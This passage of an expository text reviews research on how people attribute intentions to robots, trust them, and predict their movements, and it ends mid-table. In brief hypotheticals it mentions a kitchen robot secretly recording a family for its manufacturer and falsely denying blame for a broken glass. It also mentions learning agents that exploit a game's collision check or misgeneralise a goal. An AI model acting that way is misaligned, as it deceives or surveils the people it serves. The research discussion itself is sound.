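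People seem more likely to treat a robot as having intentions when another person appears in the scene. Marchesi and colleagues' published scene averages come to about 50 for scenes with a person and 35 for scenes without. They report no difference between social and solitary scenes, but they tested whether answers to the social scenes were correlated, not whether those scenes scored higher. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, found a similar gap when they gave the stories to 353 French speakers and cut the test down to its 12 most consistent items. The average was 50.78 when iCub was with a human and 30.62 when it was alone. The scenes also differed in other ways, including the wording of the explanations, so the human's presence may not account for the whole 20-point gap.

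The test has some weaknesses. It treats counting as a mechanical explanation, but someone who counts coins usually has a reason, so a participant who chose that sentence might still have thought that iCub wanted to know the total. Before the study, 14 philosophy graduates rated the sentences without the pictures, from 0 (totally mechanical) to 10 (totally mental). The mechanical sentences averaged 4.3, close to the middle, so the researchers rewrote 15 pairs.

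There is also no human score to compare with iCub's. Marchesi and colleagues tried to make a version with a human actor, but participants found it very strange because people don't explain a person's glance by motor calibration. They describe an earlier study by another group in which people explained pictured behaviour in much the same way whether a person or a humanoid robot performed it, though they were less confident in their answers about the robot.

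### Watching films with a robot

Photographs can't show whether a robot's actions change people's minds about it. In 2022, Agnieszka Wykowska's group at the Italian Institute of Technology published three experiments in which a total of 119 participants sat beside a real iCub and watched short documentary videos with it. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* (Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure and reports a repeat of two of the experiments in Singapore. Each participant answered half of the picture test before the videos, which lasted about four minutes in total, and the other half afterwards.

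In the first two experiments, iCub acted sociably. It greeted the participants, asked their names, made eye contact and invited them to watch the videos. It then reacted to the most dramatic moment of each video with sadness, awe or happiness, in an actor's recorded voice. These two experiments differed only in how the researchers divided the picture test between the two sittings. In the third experiment, iCub's cameras were off. It announced that it was calibrating itself, repeated the same few movements, and beeped where it had laughed or sighed in the first two.

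| Location and behaviour of iCub | Average score before | Average score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, human-like | 41.72 | 54.08 | +12.36 |
| Italy, machine-like | 43.41 | 44.97 | +1.56 |
| Singapore, human-like | 42.77 | 48.62 | +5.85 |
| Singapore, machine-like | 43.89 | 43.01 | −0.88 |

Only the human-like behaviour raised the scores. The rise in Singapore was less than half the rise in Italy, but nationality had no statistically significant effect. In Singapore, 20 of the 72 participants in the human-like condition were excluded because of technical faults, such as a failed joint or software that could not detect a face behind a mask.

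Neither the robot's looks nor its real abilities can explain the result. iCub had the same body in both conditions. An experimenter triggered its greetings by remote control, a method called Wizard of Oz, and its reactions to the films were recordings that played at fixed points. The sociable iCub had no more of a goal than the one that beeped. Both were close to the scripted cup-fetching robot, yet four minutes of well-timed reactions, such as sighs, were enough to move the Italian average past the middle of the scale.

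We can't tell from the experiments which part of the performance led people to see the robot as intentional, because the eye contact, names, voice and emotions were all presented together. Emotion may not be necessary. In *Task sharing with the humanoid robot iCub increases the likelihood of adopting the intentional stance*, Navare, Kompatsiari and colleagues (2022) had people and iCub track and detect targets together, each in a different role. Afterwards, the participants were more likely to see the robot as intentional. This task is closer than watching films to the work people might share with a robot, though iCub's face and body were present in this study too.

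### What 155 studies found, and how they measured it

iCub is one robot, and one laboratory ran most of these experiments. Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022), in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, reviewed 155 empirical studies from psychology, neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. The tendency to attribute mental states depended on the person's age and motivation, and on the robot's behaviour, appearance and identity. People attributed least to computers, more to robots and most to other humans, but this ordering seemed to depend on whether the machine behaved in a socially interactive way. The film experiments fit that pattern, since iCub's score rose only when it behaved sociably.

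Thellman and colleagues also found conflicts in the evidence, partly because some studies ask people what they think while others record their behaviour or brain activity. An experiment that Marchesi and colleagues repeated in Singapore in 2024 recorded behaviour. iCub turned its head towards one of two screens, a letter appeared on one of them, and participants had to identify it. The robot looked at the correct screen only half the time, so its gaze didn't predict where the letter would appear. People were still faster when the letter appeared where iCub was looking. The advantage was larger if iCub had first made eye contact, at 14 milliseconds rather than 5 in Italy and 17 rather than 11 in Singapore.

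Results like these suggest that people respond to a robot's gaze somewhat as they respond to a person's, whatever they might write on a questionnaire. But the results are weak evidence that people think the robot is looking for something, because a flashing arrow can also draw the eye without anyone thinking it has intentions.

Other indirect measures have the same problem. Schellen and Wykowska describe a study of mobile rubbish bins that rolled towards litter and made twisting and bowing movements, after which children often picked up the litter and put it in. The researchers concluded that the children had attributed an intention to the bins. They may be right, but the children could also have learned that a bow meant they should put litter in, as people learn that a flashing light on a car park barrier means they should insert a ticket. In another study, researchers judged whether players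 attributed intentions to a robot by whether they felt deceived when it did something unexpected in a game.

Asking people directly is not much more reliable. One research group let participants interact briefly with a remote-controlled chair, then asked which of Dennett's stances they had taken. To answer, participants had to understand the terms and recognise how they had been thinking about the chair. Schellen and Wykowska consider such introspection notoriously unreliable. They also criticise questionnaires that use pictures, including their own group's, because a considered judgement about a photograph may differ from a reaction to a robot in the room.

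Researchers have not settled on one questionnaire either. Galvez and Hanono (2024) searched 501 papers for valid and reliable self-report measures of mental state attribution to humanoid robots, and only 11 met their criteria. Most of the instruments they found measure attribution as one part of another quality. Experts from several disciplines proposed a shared vocabulary in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (2024) because they found the existing terms inconsistent. Thellman and colleagues had earlier found many different terms too, but thought that researchers mostly used them for the same thing. The lack of a common measure is probably a greater obstacle than the variety of terms, because without one nobody can tell whether a household robot that scores high in one study seems more intentional than a hospital robot that scores low in another.

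### Sociable chatbots without intentions of their own

Most people now use sociable chatbots long before they meet a robot. Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 200 US adults in April 2026 for *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*. Of these, 89% had interacted with an AI agent they considered socially intelligent, and 97.2% of that group said it was a chatbot. Only about five people named a physical robot, and 72.5% of the whole sample had never used one.

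On a scale from 1 to 5, the respondents rated current AI agents highest, at 3.95, for being pleasant and sociable. They gave the lowest rating, 2.94, to the statement that agents "act with purpose and follow their own intentions", with answers split almost evenly between agreement, neutrality and disagreement. Of the respondents, 63.5% agreed that current agents have social intelligence. The overall judgement of social intelligence correlated least with ratings of purpose and intentions, at 0.37, compared with 0.64 for recognising and responding to emotion.

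When respondents described in their own words what makes an agent socially intelligent, they mostly mentioned its behavior, such as keeping a conversation going (36%), sounding human (31.5%) or noticing the context (30%). Two people rejected the idea that any AI could be socially intelligent, because they thought social intelligence required real feeling or understanding. The others seemed willing to call a machine socially intelligent without deciding whether it feels or understands anything.

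This result does not necessarily contradict the iCub experiments, where sociable behaviour made people more willing to explain a robot in terms of what it wants and thinks, because the questions were different. In the picture test, people judge which explanation better fits a single action, which measures whether they adopt the intentional stance. Mathur and colleagues asked what AI agents in general are like, which is closer to asking what people believe about them. The same person could choose the mental explanation on iCub's slider and still disagree that AI agents follow their own intentions.

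The survey statement also combines two ideas, that a machine acts with purpose and that the purpose is its own. Someone who thinks a chatbot acts with purpose, but that the purpose belongs to the user or the company, would have no good answer. A rating near the middle may therefore reflect uncertainty about whose goals the machine pursues, as with the cup-fetching robots. Before they answered, the respondents had read definitions and seen pictures of AI agents, which may have influenced what they took social intelligence to mean.

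People's overall judgement of an agent's social intelligence may matter more for acceptance than whether they think it has intentions. Survey respondents who rated current agents as more socially intelligent were more willing to use them in the situations described, such as having a robot or chatbot raise the alarm when an elderly parent falls (a correlation of 0.40). The survey can't show which came first, since people who already like AI may judge it more generously on everything.

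### Capability, appearance and the observer

Whether people see intentions in a robot depends only loosely on what it can do. The film experiments raised perceived intent without adding any capability, and programming a robot to say one sentence objecting to being switched off might have a similar effect. Conversely, staff may see a highly autonomous warehouse cart as just a trolley.

Over a longer period, capability probably matters more. The scripted kitchen robot may look purposeful on the first morning, but after it has closed its gripper on air a few times, its owner will learn the script and predict it from the design stance. A robot that finds the cup wherever someone has left it has no such script to learn, so the intentional stance remains the easiest way to predict it. This is an inference from Dennett's account. Testing it would take months in real homes, whereas the film experiments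 lasted minutes.

Appearance has some effect, according to the studies Thellman and colleagues reviewed, but the iCub experiments can't show how much, because iCub always looks like a child. The iCub researchers told Live Science, in *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind of its own*, that it was hard to predict whether a less human-looking robot would have the same effect. This is a serious gap for anyone applying the findings to delivery robots or robot arms, because many of the cues that worked for iCub, such as eye contact, need a face.

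Whether people treat a robot as having intentions also depends on their own background. CORDIS, the European Commission's service for publishing the results of research it funds, summarises a project by Wykowska's group that ran more than 80 experiments with over 2,800 participants. Roboticists were less likely than others to take the intentional stance towards robots, and psychotherapists were more likely. CORDIS attributes this to roboticists' experience with technology and psychotherapists' experience of reasoning about other people's minds. Another possible explanation is that people who readily think about minds are more likely to become therapists.

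Personality seems to play a smaller part. Spatola and colleagues found that people who dislike ambiguity and want firm answers gave slightly more mental explanations, which fits the idea that "it wants the cup" is a quick way to make sense of a strange machine. People who enjoy effortful thinking also gave more of them, although the researchers had argued that such people would reach the more accurate mechanical explanation. The correlations were all 0.26 or lower, so personality accounts for only a few per cent of the variation in scores.

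What people hear about a machine can also change how they treat it. Schellen and Wykowska review experiments with economic games in which participants cooperated less readily when they believed their partner was a computer, and did not punish it for unfair offers. In another experiment, brain regions involved in thinking about minds were more active when people believed that a person was controlling a robotic avatar than when they believed the same avatar's actions were pre-programmed. These results are less relevant to robots than they seem, because someone who thinks a human is at the controls can attribute the intentions to the human rather than to the robot.

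These results therefore partly support the claim that the difference between automation and intelligent robots depends on how people perceive them. A change in a robot's manner alone can lead people to explain its actions by its wishes. But the picture test measures only which explanation people choose, not whether those who choose the mental one will also cooperate with the robot, rely on it or suspect its motives. The experiments also do not show what happens when a robot becomes more autonomous but its outward behavior stays the same.

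The risk for people in the kitchen is that they treat the robot in a way that doesn't match what it can do. Someone won over by a scripted robot's greeting may expect it to look for the cup on the draining board, and may leave a glass where the gripper is about to close. Someone who mistakes a capable planner for a simple machine may block its path with a chair to keep it out of the room, and be startled when it comes in through the other door.

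## How does trust change when a machine seems to have intentions?

Someone who thinks a kitchen robot has intentions can doubt whether those intentions are good for them, as well as whether the robot works. For example, a robot that never drops a cup might still record the family's arguments for its manufacturer. Psychologists developed one model of trust in colleagues and another of trust in machines, and the two differ most in how they treat motives.

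### Two models of trust

How far one person trusts another at work depends mainly on beliefs about the other's ability, integrity and benevolence, according to *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). Ability is skill in the matter at hand, integrity is keeping to principles the trusting person accepts, and benevolence is wanting to do that person good, apart from any selfish motive. In the paper's example, a junior employee confesses a mistake to a manager who might become their mentor. A skilled and honest manager who feels no attachment to the employee may use the information to help the company at the employee's expense. A kind manager who doesn't understand the company may mention the mistake to the wrong person.

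Predictability alone is not enough for trust. Mayer and colleagues point out that a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, which is why nobody will risk bringing any. They also limit their definition of trust to parties whom the trusting person sees as acting "with volition". On a strict reading, people can rely on a dishwasher but can't trust it, and whether they can trust a robot depends partly on whether they see it as acting with volition.

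Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviews research on pilots, ships' crews, drivers and plant operators, and describes three bases of trust in machines. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably. Process is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. Lee and See match each basis to one of the beliefs in Mayer and colleagues' model.

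| Trust in a machine | Trust in a person | The same doubt about a kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Ability | Does it drop cups? |
| Process | Integrity | Does it follow a sensible rule when a child is near? |
| Purpose | Benevolence | Whose interests does it serve? |

The match between purpose and benevolence is the loosest of the three. Lee and See's account of purpose covers both the designers' intent and a good disposition towards the user, but a machine can fulfil the first without having the second. A slot machine, for example, does what its designers intended when it takes the gambler's money. In a factory the two usually coincide, since companies don't install pump controllers to work against their operators. They may not coincide in a robot that a supermarket lends to its customers.

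Trust in machines can also develop in a different order from trust in people. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter early in a working relationship and benevolence to matter more later, because it takes time to find out whether a colleague cares. Lee and See describe an experiment in which operators read a description of what some automation was for and strongly trusted its purpose from the start. Buyers of household robots are in a similar position, because they have read the advertisements before they see the robot work.

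Lee and See add that trust between people is less fragile when it rests on understanding the other person's motives than when it rests on reliability alone. If the same is true of robots, an owner who believes the robot is on their side will more easily forgive it for breaking a glass, but may also take longer to notice that its gripper is faulty.

### Whose benevolence?

Lee and See hold that automation "lacks intentionality", so it cannot be loyal or kind, although it does embody its designers' intentions. Lyons and colleagues take this to mean that people who call automation benevolent are describing its designers. For example, a nurse who says that an infusion pump looks after the patient is crediting the engineers who added the alarm.

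*Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics* (Carli and Najjar, 2021) discusses a philosophical version of this view, which calls trust in a machine "translated trust" because it follows from trust in the expert behind the machine. On this view, people can trust only someone who is free to let them down and whom they can blame for doing so. A robot's behaviour always results from how people programmed it, so the blame belongs with a person.

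This works well for a dishwasher, because the designer decided in advance everything it would do. It becomes doubtful when a robot has to weigh competing aims. Suppose a kitchen robot's owner asks for tea quickly while a child is asleep in the next room and the floor is wet. The robot has to trade speed against noise and the risk of a spill. If an engineer fixed the weight of each aim, the result still reflects the engineer's judgement, even though the engineer never thought about this situation. If the weights came from training, the engineer may have meant well but still produced a robot that puts speed first, much as the coin-collecting agent learned to run to the right.

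The aims may also belong to different people. An elderly man may want to skip lunch without his daughter knowing, while his daughter, who pays for the robot, wants to know whenever he does. The designers can wish both of them well without having decided whose wishes the robot will put first. This doesn't give the robot any goodwill of its own, but the man can no longer judge whether it will keep his secret by whether its makers are decent people.

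Lyons and colleagues expect that as machines become more autonomous and human-like, people may begin to attribute intentions to the machines themselves, rather than speak of a machine's intentions as shorthand for the designer's. Lee and See had earlier anticipated that people might attribute motives to automation once it became sophisticated and could speak.

Carli and Najjar accept much of the philosophical argument but think it settles little in practice, since people feel trust before they reason about it. They recommend that designers work out the minimum level of trust a robot needs to do its job well and safely, and focus on making it trustworthy. They treat trustworthiness as a property of the robot, such as competence, and trust as a state of the person. A designer who only tries to increase trust is therefore trying to change the user's state of mind without improving the robot.

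### Security robots with stated intentions

If people care about a robot's own aims, telling them what those aims are should affect their trust. Lyons and other researchers tested this in *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021) with a video of a robot guarding an entrance. The robot let visitors in if it could verify their credentials and otherwise told them to return to the security checkpoint. It also used a non-lethal weapon on one of the three visitors, an actor working with the researchers.

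The 320 participants were split into eight groups, which differed in whether the robot was reliable and which of four social intents the researchers said it had. Reliability affected both participants' trust, meaning their willingness to be vulnerable to the robot, and their judgement of how trustworthy it was. Stated intent reportedly affected only the judgement of trustworthiness. In their later review, Lyons and colleagues add that a stated intent of self-sacrifice led people to see more benevolence and integrity in the robot than the other intents did.

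Participants may have thought the self-sacrificing robot was noble, or they may simply have inferred that a robot that puts people's safety before its own probably won't fire to protect itself. That inference is useful even if the robot has no mind. The experiment measured reactions to a statement and a video, so participants were in no danger from the robot. Someone standing at the real entrance might give less weight to a reassuring description and more to the weapon.

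A follow-up study, *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent as Predictors* (Lyons, Jessup and Vo, 2024), varied how much authority the robot had to make its own decisions. The 340 participants, recruited online, trusted the robot more when it was described as having benevolent intent than when it was described as having self-protective intent. Several results suggested that intent mattered most when the robot could decide for itself whether to act on it.

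We would expect this pattern if autonomy makes a robot's aims relevant. A robot that must follow a fixed rule will do the same thing whatever its intentions are said to be, so a visitor learns nothing useful from being told them. When the robot can choose, its aim is the best guide to what it will do. Good intentions did not remove every objection, since people in both experiments were more favourable towards using such robots in military settings than in public ones.

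### Free cookies from a robot

In a different set of experiments, participants weren't told what the robot intended, and many assumed its intentions were bad. Earlier research by Vonasch and colleagues had found that people were less willing to eat a stranger's cookie if the stranger also offered to pay them to eat it. Standard economics predicts the opposite, since a cookie and some money should be worth more than a cookie alone. The researchers explained that people expect others to act in their own interest. When someone is too generous and gives no good reason, people imagine a hidden reason, for example that the cookie is poisoned. The researchers call these imagined drawbacks phantom costs.

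*Too good to be true* (Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2024) repeated the experiment with a robot. The giver was either a casually dressed man in his twenties or Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall. Both said, in the same words, that they had been eating with friends and had some cookies left over, and asked whether the passer-by would like one. In half of the conditions, they also offered the passer-by two dollars to eat it.

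One part of the study took place indoors at a New Zealand university, where passers-by did not know they were in an experiment. Nao stood on a table, and a researcher who looked like a student working at a laptop nearby controlled it. In the other part, Americans saw a photograph of the man or the robot online, read a description of the scene and said what they would do. The researchers analysed data from 224 participants in person and 466 online, after excluding people with dietary restrictions, people who had guessed that it was a study and a few others.

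| Giver and setting | Participants | Refused the cookie alone | Refused the cookie and $2 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, in person | 116 | 39.3% | 70.0% | 30.7 |
| Human, in person | 108 | 35.2% | 75.9% | 40.7 |
| Robot, online | 231 | 46.9% | 60.2% | 13.3 |
| Human, online | 235 | 74.4% | 88.1% | 13.7 |

The money made people more likely to refuse in all four comparisons, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between the robot and the man. In person, people were about equally likely to accept from either. Online, they were much more willing to accept from the robot, partly because many had a rule against taking food from strangers. This was a reason 126 people gave for their choice about the man, but only 38 gave it for the robot. The gap between the two settings is harder to interpret, because the participants came from different countries and only the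 in-person group could smell the cookies.

People's explanations suggest that they were suspicious. When the robot offered money in person, 28 of 60 people gave reasons that the researchers classed as phantom costs, compared with 7 of 56 when it offered only a cookie.

The paper's full title says that people "infer bad intentions", which goes somewhat beyond the online participants' ratings. On average, participants were suspicious of the man when he offered money but only unsure about the robot when it did. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that the robot had good intentions fell from 5.15 to 4.37 when it offered money, still slightly above the midpoint of 4. Agreement that it had hidden reasons rose from 2.84 to 3.97, about the midpoint. For the man, agreement fell from 5.12 to 3.25 for good intentions and rose from 3.32 to 5.08 for hidden reasons.

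It is also unclear whom they suspected. Many participants noticed that robots don't eat or have friends, so the story about leftovers made no sense. Some concluded that somebody else had made the cookies and distrusted that person, which fits the idea of translated trust. Others were reassured because Nao was a robot, and one didn't think a robot would poison them. A vending machine that paid people to eat its biscuits might also put them off, even if nobody thought the machine intended harm. The experiment did not include such a machine, so it can't separate suspicion of the robot from suspicion of its owner.

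Another difficulty is that the people who stopped to talk to the robot may have been unusually curious or trusting. At the university, 388 people noticed the robot and walked on, while only 17 did this to the man. Another 21 people took cookies from the robot without waiting for an offer, and eight pressed its power button repeatedly. Nobody treated the man this way. The people who helped themselves were probably not worried about the robot's hidden motives.

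Still, the results suggest that a robot that does more for people than they expect should explain why. Online participants who thought the robot had explained its offer well also tended to think it had better intentions (a correlation of 0.54) and to suspect fewer hidden reasons (−0.38). People might respond better to a shop robot offering free samples if it mentioned that the bakery was trying out a recipe.

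### Following advice that was random

People can also trust a machine beyond what it can do, which Lee and See call overtrust. This happened with automation long before people worried about robots' intentions. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people trust a robot too much in a simulated drone war. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on each image marked the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether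 it had been marked as showing enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot described itself as fallible and told participants that the final decision was theirs. It disagreed at random with half of their first answers, whether right or wrong, and participants never found out which of their answers were correct.

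One experiment, with 135 participants, compared a life-sized humanoid robot in the room with a projection of it on a screen. When the robot disagreed, people changed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The robot's physical presence made no difference. In the other experiment, conducted online, 423 participants changed their answer 67.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. In 66.7% of cases, they also reversed the decision about the missile that their first answer implied.

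The odds explain the fall in accuracy. If people are right 65% of the time and a robot disagrees with them at random, the robot is right in only about 35% of those disagreements. Someone who always gave in would also be right about 35% of the time, and the participants, who gave in about two-thirds of the time, came fairly close to that.

However, giving in was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Participants were on average only about 56% confident in their first answers, and those who changed their minds had been less confident than those who did not. Participants also rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their own at 2.85. If the robot really had been better, it would have made sense to follow it. They also could not easily have noticed that its advice was worthless, because a robot that was right 90% of the time would have agreed with a typical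 participant in about seven of the 12 rounds, and the random one agreed in six.

Human-likeness made little difference. The online participants worked with one of three robots. When it disagreed, they changed their answer in 67.9% of cases if it was an expressive humanoid, 68.9% if it was a plain machine that had a camera and talked in the same way, and 65.1% if the plain machine only displayed its verdict in a text box. The more sociable designs had only small statistical effects. People's ratings of the robot's intelligence predicted their behaviour better than its human-likeness did. Those who rated it as more intelligent were more likely to change both their answers and their decisions about firing.

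These results concern beliefs about ability. The robot had no apparent reason to mislead anyone, so participants did not need to think about its motives, whereas people immediately question the motives of a stranger who pays them to eat his cookies. The same person could therefore follow a robot's advice too readily and refuse its gift. It would be more informative to test advice from a military robot made by the enemy, because people would have reason to doubt its loyalty as well as its vision.

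The experiments also had no human adviser, so they do not show that people defer to robots more than to each other. One study that Lee and See cite suggests the opposite, since people were more likely to leave an automated aid unused than a human one, even though they said they preferred the automated kind.

### Can a robot repair trust?

Relationships between people often survive mistakes because the person at fault tries to repair the damage. In *From 'automation' to 'autonomy'*, de Visser, Pak and Shaw (2018) want engineers to give autonomous machines a similar ability to build trust and restore it when something goes wrong. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) defines trust repair as an autonomous system's attempt to increase a person's trust after doing something, intentionally or not, that reduced it.

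Suppose the kitchen robot breaks a glass. It could apologise, deny responsibility by claiming that the glass was already cracked, or explain that sunlight on the worktop hid the rim from its camera. The explanation is useful even if the owner sees the robot as a mere machine, because the owner can then lower the blind. An error code on a dishwasher is useful in the same way. An apology shows that the robot detected the breakage, which is useful to know because a robot that missed it might carry on working among the splinters. Beyond that, an apology helps only if the owner hears regret or a commitment to do better, and the commitment means nothing unless something in the software changes. A denial may preserve the owner's belief in the robot's ability, but if it turns out to be false, the owner will doubt the robot's integrity too.

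None of these responses would do much to restore trust in a family that found out the robot had been recording its arguments. The family is worried about whose interests the robot serves, and a clear account of how it made the recordings could deepen that worry. Lee and See cite research on organisations in which formal rules failed to restore trust after a breach of fundamental values, and sometimes damaged it further. A new page of privacy settings from the manufacturer might have the same effect.

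Experiments on trust repair have become more common since the mid-2010s, but their results conflict. According to the 2023 paper, a 2022 review of the research on robots by Esterwood and Robert found no consistency in the effects. One possible reason is that the same apology can follow different kinds of failure, such as dropping a cup or revealing a secret. Another is that participants who see the robot as an agent may take its words as a real apology, while others treat them as a recording.

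Holbrook and colleagues mention an experiment in which a robot made an obvious mistake and then reacted with human-like expressions and tones of voice. People rated it as more trustworthy than a neutral version that had made no mistake, apparently because they inferred that it was intelligent enough to notice the mistake. The two versions differed in manner as well as in whether they made a mistake, so the result doesn't establish that a good reaction can more than make up for an error. An expressive robot that made no mistake might have been rated even higher.

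Trust can also recover without any act by the machine. Lee and See describe research on warning systems in which false alarms made people slower to respond, but a rumour that understated the false alarm rate cancelled this effect. This can happen without people attributing intentions to the alarm, and it left them with more confidence than the alarm deserved. A persuasive apology from a robot could also lead people to trust it too much. If the fault in its camera remains, an owner who has forgiven it will leave another glass within reach. Testing whether people's trust after a repair matches what the robot can now do would be more useful than testing only whether trust has risen.

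### When does perceived intent matter?

Researchers can test whether a reaction depends on perceived intent by keeping a machine's behaviour the same and changing only what people believe controls it. Lee and See describe such an experiment in a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could hand over control of a pump to an automatic controller or to someone they believed was another operator, but the same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases.

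People who believed their partner was human were more likely to hand over control if they thought others saw them as untrustworthy. This belief had no effect on people who knew their partner was a machine, whose decisions depended more closely on how much they trusted it. The researchers suggested that operators feel solely responsible for what automation does but share responsibility with a colleague. The experiment shows that social concerns can change how people delegate even when the pump's performance stays the same. It does not show whether people would treat a robot like a colleague or like automation.

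Perceived intent is least necessary for explaining the results of the drone experiments. A text box influenced people almost as much as a talking humanoid did, so belief in the machine's competence can explain nearly all of the deference. That belief also explains the effect of reliability on trust in the security robot and the value of hearing why a glass broke.

Reliability can't explain why a robot's stated intent mattered, because a self-protective robot may check passes just as well as a benevolent one. People must have had some view of what the robot would try to do, though they need not have thought it had a mind.

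Explaining why people refused the cookies does require someone whose motives they could distrust, because Nao handed over the cookie and the coin equally well. That could be the robot or the person who put it on the table. A direct test would keep the robot and its offer the same, but tell some passers-by that a bakery had sent it and others that it had decided to make the offer itself. If refusals varied only with the bakery's reputation, people would be trusting or distrusting the designer's intentions, as Lee and See supposed. If people also became more suspicious when told that the robot had made the choice itself, they would be treating its intentions as separate from those of the people behind it.

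## Can people predict a robot that chooses its own actions?

Someone who fully trusts the kitchen robot's motives still has to know where its arm is about to go. If the robot chooses its own actions, they can't predict this by learning a fixed sequence of movements. But people had trouble predicting machines long before robots could choose many of their own actions, and some of the best-documented cases come from airliner cockpits.

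### Surprises in the cockpit

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on conversations with pilots, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. Pilots of highly automated airliners asked what the automation was doing, why it had done something and what it would do next. They also asked how they had got into a particular mode, a setting that determines how the system responds. For example, a pilot may enter 3.3 to descend at 3.3 degrees. If the system is in a mode where 3.3 means 3,300 feet per minute, the aircraft will descend several times too fast.

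*Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) uses that term for cases where the system surprises the flight crew by acting or failing to act. According to Woods and Sarter, crews rarely noticed from their displays that they had misunderstood the system. They usually noticed from the aircraft's behaviour. It might fly past the point where it should have started to descend, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. Most of these surprises did no harm, but a few contributed to accidents because the crew noticed too late.

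The risk is greatest when the system acts without having just been instructed to, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives them little information about what it is doing and will do next. A household robot that plans its own route is designed to act without such instructions, and in most homes its users probably won't fully understand it.

To some people, cockpit automation already seemed to have a will of its own. Woods and Sarter repeat a joke that defines an agent as a program whose interface is so obscure that the user has to think of the program as "a quirky, but powerful, person". Sarter and Woods (1993) had earlier referred to "apparently animate, agent-like machines" in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*.

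Pilots sometimes couldn't tell what the flight management systems that Sarter and Woods studied would do, even though those systems were automation. This counts against a sharp boundary between automation and robots that act on goals, although the autopilot that Lyons and colleagues contrast with a robot wingman may be easy to check.

However, the surprises have different causes. When Woods and Sarter presented designers with evidence of these problems, some replied that the system had "performed as designed". An engineer who knew the current mode and its rules could have predicted the aircraft's behaviour, but the pilots didn't have that information. A planning robot's actions in an unfamiliar kitchen aren't specified in advance, so even an engineer who knew its goal and penalties might have to run the planner to find out what it would do.

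Some remedies are the same for automation and robots. Woods and Sarter wanted displays that show what should happen next, and praised the moving map for showing pilots where the aircraft is heading. They also warned that automation can silently compensate for a problem, such as ice on a wing, until it nears its limits and the crew has to take over unprepared. A good human colleague would have mentioned that the aircraft was getting hard to handle. Similarly, a robot could report that its gripper is slipping before it drops a jug.

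### Predictability, legibility and explicability

Predictability is how closely a robot's actions match what an observer who knows its goal would expect. If the owner asked for the blue cup, a robot that reaches straight for it is predictable. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the goal from the robot's actions. A guest who didn't hear the request has to work out from the arm's movement whether the robot is reaching for the blue cup or the red one beside it.

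Lyons and colleagues use a third term, explicability, from a 2019 taxonomy by Chakraborti and other researchers. An action is explicable if it fits what the observer believes the robot intends. If the robot opens the washing machine on its way to the cup, the owner will probably find this inexplicable. An explicable action can still be unpredictable. If two ways round the table are equally short, either makes sense, but the owner can't know which the robot will take.

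People can often put up with an action they can't explain if it doesn't affect their own part of the task. Lyons and colleagues describe *Team Space Fortress*, a video game in which one player draws a fortress's fire while the other shoots at it. Software agents that learned the game spun their spacecraft as they flew, possibly because the game checked for collisions only at the centre of the ship. The spinning looked strange but didn't stop a human partner from cooperating with them. A kitchen robot that twirled its gripper might be just as easy to work with, as long as the twirling didn't put anyone in danger.

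### Two cups and a curved reach

Predictability and legibility can conflict, as Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa showed mathematically in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013). They assume that an observer expects a robot to move efficiently. If *G* is the goal, ξ is a complete path to it and *C* is the cost of a path, such as its length, then the observer's expectations are:

P(ξ | G) ∝ e^(−C(ξ))

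The more efficient a path is, the more strongly someone who knows the robot's goal expects it. The most predictable movement is therefore the most efficient one, often a nearly straight reach.

An observer who doesn't know the goal has to reason in the other direction, from the movement to the goal. Suppose they have seen only the opening movement, *o*. Bayes' rule gives their belief in each possible goal:

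P(G | o) = P(o | G) P(G) / Σ P(o | G′) P(G′)

P(*G*) is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand, and the sum covers all the goals they are considering. To estimate P(*o* | *G*), Dragan and colleagues compare the cheapest complete path that begins with this opening movement with the cheapest path from the start:

P(o | G) ∝ e^−(C(o) + V(q, G) − V(s, G))

Here *s* is the starting point, *q* is where the hand is now, and *V* is the lowest cost of any path from a point to the goal. The exponent measures how large a detour the movement so far would be if the robot were heading for *G*. A movement is legible when it would be a small detour on the way to the true goal and a large one on the way to any other. The legibility score for a whole movement averages the observer's belief in the true goal over time, giving more weight to early moments.

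Suppose the robot is reaching for the blue cup, with the red cup to its right, and a guest thinks both goals are equally likely. A direct opening movement has a likelihood of 0.6 if the robot is going for the blue cup and 0.5 if it is going for the red one. After seeing it, the guest gives the blue cup a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 0.55. If the arm swings out to the left first, the likelihoods are lower for both goals, at 0.3 for the blue cup and 0.05 for the red one. The guest then gives the blue cup a probability of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05), or about 0.86.

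When the robot is going for the blue cup, the curved movement is half as likely as the direct one, so it is less predictable. But it is more informative, because it is six times as likely when the robot is going for the blue cup as when it is going for the red one. The direct movement is only 1.2 times as likely.

How useful the curve is depends on what the guest believed beforehand:

| Belief in the blue cup beforehand | After the direct movement | After the curved movement |
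|---|---|---|
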